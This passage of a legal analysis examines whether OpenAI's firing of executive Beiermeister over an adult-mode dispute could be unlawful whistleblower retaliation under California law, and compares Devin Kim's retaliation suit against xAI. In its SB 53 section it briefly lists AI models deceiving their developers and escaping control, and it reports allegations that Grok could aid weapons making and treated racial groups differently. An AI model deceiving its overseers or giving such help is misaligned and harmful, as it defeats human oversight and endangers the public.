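Adult mode makes this harder to judge because it was limited to text. Federal child-pornography law covers images and video, while a written story about a fictional child is illegal mainly if it is legally obscene. But Beiermeister would need only reasonable grounds for thinking that OpenAI was breaking the law, even if she was wrong.

Her concern about teenagers is less clear-cut. Some laws restrict giving sexual material to minors, so a specific warning that ChatGPT was doing this could qualify. But OpenAI had not launched adult mode when it fired her. Section 1102.5 protects information that "discloses a violation", and OpenAI could argue that a prediction about an unreleased feature does not disclose one. Her claim would be stronger if she had pointed to something ChatGPT was already doing.

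Section 1102.5 covers reports of lawbreaking, so it would not protect a general objection to erotica for adults. Nor would it protect a warning that users might become emotionally dependent on ChatGPT, unless Beiermeister tied the warning to a suspected breach of a particular law. This is so even though both concerns may be good reasons not to launch a product.

The section separately protects employees who refuse to take part in illegal activity. That would help Beiermeister only if she had refused to work on something unlawful, and nobody has reported that she did.

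### Proving that the disclosure mattered

If Beiermeister had made a protected disclosure, she would have to connect it to the firing. The California Supreme Court explained how in the case of Wallen Lawson, who managed a sales territory for the paint company PPG. Lawson alleged that his supervisor told him to tint slow-selling paint the wrong color so the store would have to sell it at a discount and PPG would not have to buy it back. He made two anonymous complaints to the company's ethics hotline and told the supervisor he would not take part. PPG eventually told the supervisor to stop the practice but left him in charge of Lawson. Some months later, it fired Lawson for failing to meet the goals of a performance plan.

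A federal trial court ruled for PPG because Lawson had not shown that his poor performance was a pretext. It had used a three-step test from *McDonnell Douglas v. Green*, a 1973 discrimination case. The employee first presents a basic case, the employer then gives a legitimate reason, and the employee must finally prove that this reason is a pretext. Justice Kruger (2022), in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc*, wrote for a unanimous court that this was the wrong test for whistleblowers. Section 1102.6 of the Labor Code sets a different one:

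1. The employee must show that the protected disclosure was a "contributing factor" in the firing. The standard of proof is a preponderance of the evidence, which means more likely than not.
2. The employer must then show that it would have fired the employee anyway for "legitimate, independent reasons". It must do so by clear and convincing evidence, which means roughly that this is highly probable.

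A contributing factor is one that "tends to affect in any way the outcome of the decision", a definition Kruger quotes from a federal case. It need not be the main reason or even a large one. The court decided only which test the federal courts should use, not whether PPG had retaliated against Lawson.

The ruling makes a mixed-motive case much easier to win. Beiermeister could lose under the older test if the colleague's complaint was a genuine reason for firing her. Section 1102.6 would let her accept that OpenAI took the complaint seriously and still get past the first step by showing that a protected disclosure also influenced the decision.

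OpenAI would then have to prove that it would have fired her even if she had kept quiet, not just that it could have. It would have a strong case if it had recently fired another vice president for similar conduct, but a weak one if it had only sent others to a training course for it.

The public facts probably would not be enough for Beiermeister to meet the first step. The rough calculations earlier put the chance of retaliation between 12% and a little over 40%, depending on the assumptions, and she would need more than 50%. Those figures include retaliation for any objection to adult mode, even objections the law does not protect, so the chance of unlawful retaliation is lower. But a lawsuit would let her demand internal documents, and a few messages could greatly change these estimates.

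### The 90-day presumption

Since January 2024, the first step has been easier for some employees. If an employer punishes someone within 90 days of certain protected activity, the law presumes the two are connected until the employer presents its own evidence. This rule is in section 98.6 of the Labor Code, as published by FindLaw, and a similar rule covers complaints about equal pay.

It is less clear whether the presumption helps whistleblowers. Section 1102.5 does not contain one, and the California Department of Industrial Relations does not list one for it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 497* (2023), an analysis of the bill that created the presumption, states that section 1102.5 already had its own, but this seems to be a mistake. But section 98.6 also covers conduct protected by the chapter of the Labor Code that includes section 1102.5, so a whistleblower can bring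 a claim under both sections and argue that the presumption applies through section 98.6.

If that argument worked, the dates would help Beiermeister. Altman announced adult mode on October 14, 2025, and the 90th day after that was January 12, 2026, so any objection she raised after the announcement fell within 90 days of a firing in early January. She would still need to show that the objection was a protected disclosure and that OpenAI knew about it, so the presumption would not help her if she had objected to a lawful feature.

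OpenAI could also rebut the presumption fairly easily. The California Senate Judiciary Committee gives the example of a worker caught stealing the day after exercising a legal right. The employer can still fire the worker because it can prove the theft. A dated discrimination complaint and a record of an inquiry would serve the same purpose here, although discrimination is harder to verify than theft.

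Employer groups opposed the presumption partly because courts already considered timing and had sometimes found a three-month gap too long to suggest a connection. The bill's author cited a state report showing that, without the presumption, just over 90% of retaliation claims filed with the Labor Commissioner were dismissed. Some of those claims were presumably weak, but others may have failed because the employer held the evidence.

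### Why California's AI whistleblower law probably would not apply

A newer California law, SB 53, has protected some whistleblowers at the leading AI companies since January 1, 2026, days before OpenAI fired Beiermeister. It extends existing protections for reporting legal violations to cover reports of catastrophic risks, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. An employee can therefore be protected for warning about a catastrophic risk even if it breaks no law.

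The law covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of "critical safety incidents". Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) lists these incidents, which include:

- theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, that results in injury, death or property damage;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
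- a model deceiving its developer in a way that increases catastrophic risk.

Beiermeister might have been a covered employee, since product policy at OpenAI included rules against cyber misuse as well as sexual content, but her reported concerns would fall outside the law. A catastrophic risk must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of a few specified kinds, such as help with making a biological weapon. Many suicides over several years would not fit that definition, even if erotic chats contributed to them.

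SB 53 also protects reports that a company has violated the act, such as by making false statements about catastrophic risks, according to the bill's summary. Nobody has reported that Beiermeister raised a concern of this kind. If she had, she could have taken it to a manager, the state attorney general or federal authorities, according to the National Law Review.

Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous way to report such dangers internally. This may be one reason OpenAI revised its raising-concerns policy that January.

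### The colleague's complaint and an honest mistake

OpenAI's defense would rest on the male colleague's complaint. In 2025, the US Supreme Court unanimously held in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* that the federal ban on job discrimination protects every individual in the same way. Until then, some federal courts had required more evidence from members of majority groups, including men. Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, said her employer had denied her a promotion and then demoted her because of her sexual orientation. The lower courts had ruled against her partly because she had not shown "background circumstances" suggesting that her employer was unusual in discriminating against the majority.

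A man who says a manager passed him over because of his sex must therefore meet the same standard as a woman. *Ames* gave OpenAI an ordinary legal reason to take the complaint seriously, since ignoring it could have led to a lawsuit. This somewhat weakens Landymore's suggestion that politics explains the firing, because a company indifferent to the Trump administration's views would have faced the same legal risk. But *Ames* does not make the complaint more likely to be true, and the colleague would still have to prove that Beiermeister treated him worse because he was a man.

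OpenAI would not have to prove that the colleague's allegation was true to defend the firing. In *Guz v. Bechtel* (2000), an age-discrimination case, the California Supreme Court explained that an employer's honest reasons need not be wise or correct as long as they are not discriminatory. If OpenAI sincerely believed the colleague, and a protected disclosure played no part in its decision, Beiermeister would lose a retaliation claim even if she could prove that the colleague was wrong.

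In *Cotran v. Rollins Hudig Hall* (1998), a company fired a vice president after two women accused him of sexual harassment. A jury found that he had not harassed them, but the California Supreme Court held that the jury should instead have decided whether the company reached a reasonable conclusion in good faith after an appropriate investigation. The case concerned an implied promise not to fire him without good cause, and it is not known whether Beiermeister had such a promise.

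An honest belief helps the employer less if retaliation was also a motive. Kruger wrote that an employee can still meet the first step when the employer had a genuine, nonretaliatory reason, as long as retaliation contributed too. OpenAI could still rely on its belief at the second step, but it would have to show that it would have fired Beiermeister for that belief alone. That would be much easier to show after a careful inquiry than after a quick conversation with one witness.

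The reason for the firing must also be independent of the disclosure. Suppose a manager who resented Beiermeister's warnings encouraged the colleague to complain about her, and a different executive then fired Beiermeister in good faith. OpenAI might still be liable, because the manager's retaliation would have started the process that led to the firing. There is no evidence that this happened.

Under these rules, the outcome depends on which of the four explanations of the firing is true. OpenAI should win if it fired Beiermeister only because of the complaint, whether the complaint was well founded or an honest mistake. If a protected disclosure also contributed to the decision, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have fired her anyway. If the complaint was a pretext, Beiermeister would have a strong claim only if the real reason was a protected disclosure. If the real reason was irritation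 at her objections to a lawful product, OpenAI's public denial could be false without the firing being illegal under section 1102.5.

### How Devin Kim's case against xAI compares

A lawsuit against Elon Musk's company xAI shows what a more detailed retaliation claim looks like. Devin Kim, an engineer whom xAI fired in September 2025, sued the company and its owner, SpaceX, on June 9, 2026. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that neither company immediately responded to a request for comment. No ruling or settlement appears to have been reported, so Kim's allegations remain untested.

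According to the complaint, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Devin Kim vs. X.AI Corp. and Space Exploration Technologies Corp* (2026), Kim began warning in December 2024 that xAI spent too little on safety. He later warned that its chatbot, Grok, could help people make bombs or biological weapons and treated racial groups differently. In August 2025, he allegedly sent the legal department a written report on discrimination, and his supervisor, xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, received a copy. Kim says he updated Musk on the project on Friday, September 12, and that Ba fired him the following Monday, shortly before Kim was due to present his findings to xAI's leaders.

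| What a claim needs | What Kim alleges | What is public about Beiermeister |
|---|---|---|
| Dated warnings | Several, from December 2024 to September 2025 | No dates |
| Recipients with authority | His supervisor, the head of legal and Musk | Unnamed colleagues |
| A suspected breach of law | Laws on weapons information, discrimination and misleading consumers | Concerns about minors and child-exploitation content, with no law named |
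| A decision-maker who knew | Ba, who had a copy of the report | Not known |
| Doubts about the stated reason | Ba kept changing it | It seems to have stayed the same |

Kim brings claims under sections 1102.5 and 98.6. His August report came well within 90 days of the firing, so he may be able to use the presumption. Kim also alleges that Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, joined the termination meeting by phone and said there was no basis for the firing. The claim that Ba changed his explanation comes from what Hendrycks told Kim that night, so Hendrycks would be an important witness. He might not seem neutral, because he co-founded the Center for AI Safety, which made Kim its president shortly before the lawsuit.

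Even this claim could fail over what counts as a violation. The federal law Kim cites on weapons information generally requires that the person sharing the information intend it to help commit a violent crime, or know that the recipient intends to use it that way. A chatbot that might answer a dangerous question does not obviously meet that standard. Kim also cites a passage of California law declaring that people should not face discrimination in the use of AI, but xAI could argue that the passage states a policy without imposing a duty on the company. Kim would need only reasonable cause to believe that xAI was breaking the law, but a court could find some of his beliefs too speculative.

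The complaint also alleges that xAI fired Kim partly to stop his equity from vesting. That motive would not defeat his whistleblower claim, because a protected disclosure need only be a contributing factor in the firing.

Kim's complaint is detailed, but that does not make it true. It gives only his side, and his lawyers had every reason to include whatever helped him. Beiermeister has not tried to make a case, so the gaps in the public record do not mean that she lacks one. She may also have less reason to sue because she found a new job within about six months, which would limit any claim for lost wages. However, lost equity in OpenAI could be worth far more than those wages.

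### Which records would decide the matter

The most useful records would show exactly what Beiermeister reported. Safety reviews for adult mode, emails to her managers and any reports to OpenAI's hotline could show whether she identified illegal material or argued against a lawful product. If the records contained only objections to a lawful product, a claim under section 1102.5 would probably fail before a court had to decide why OpenAI fired her.

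If she did make a protected disclosure, the next step would be to examine messages between the people who decided to fire her, which could show whether they knew what she had reported and whether it bothered them. A message such as "this also solves our adult mode problem" would be strong evidence of a second motive, although she would still have to connect that problem to her disclosure.

OpenAI would need its investigation file and its records of how it had treated other senior staff accused of similar conduct. If lawyers ran the inquiry, the company might try to keep their notes confidential, but relying on the inquiry in its defense would probably force it to hand them over. Interviews with several witnesses, including Beiermeister, would help show that OpenAI honestly believed the complaint, while a termination letter drafted before the interviews would suggest that it had already decided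 on the firing.
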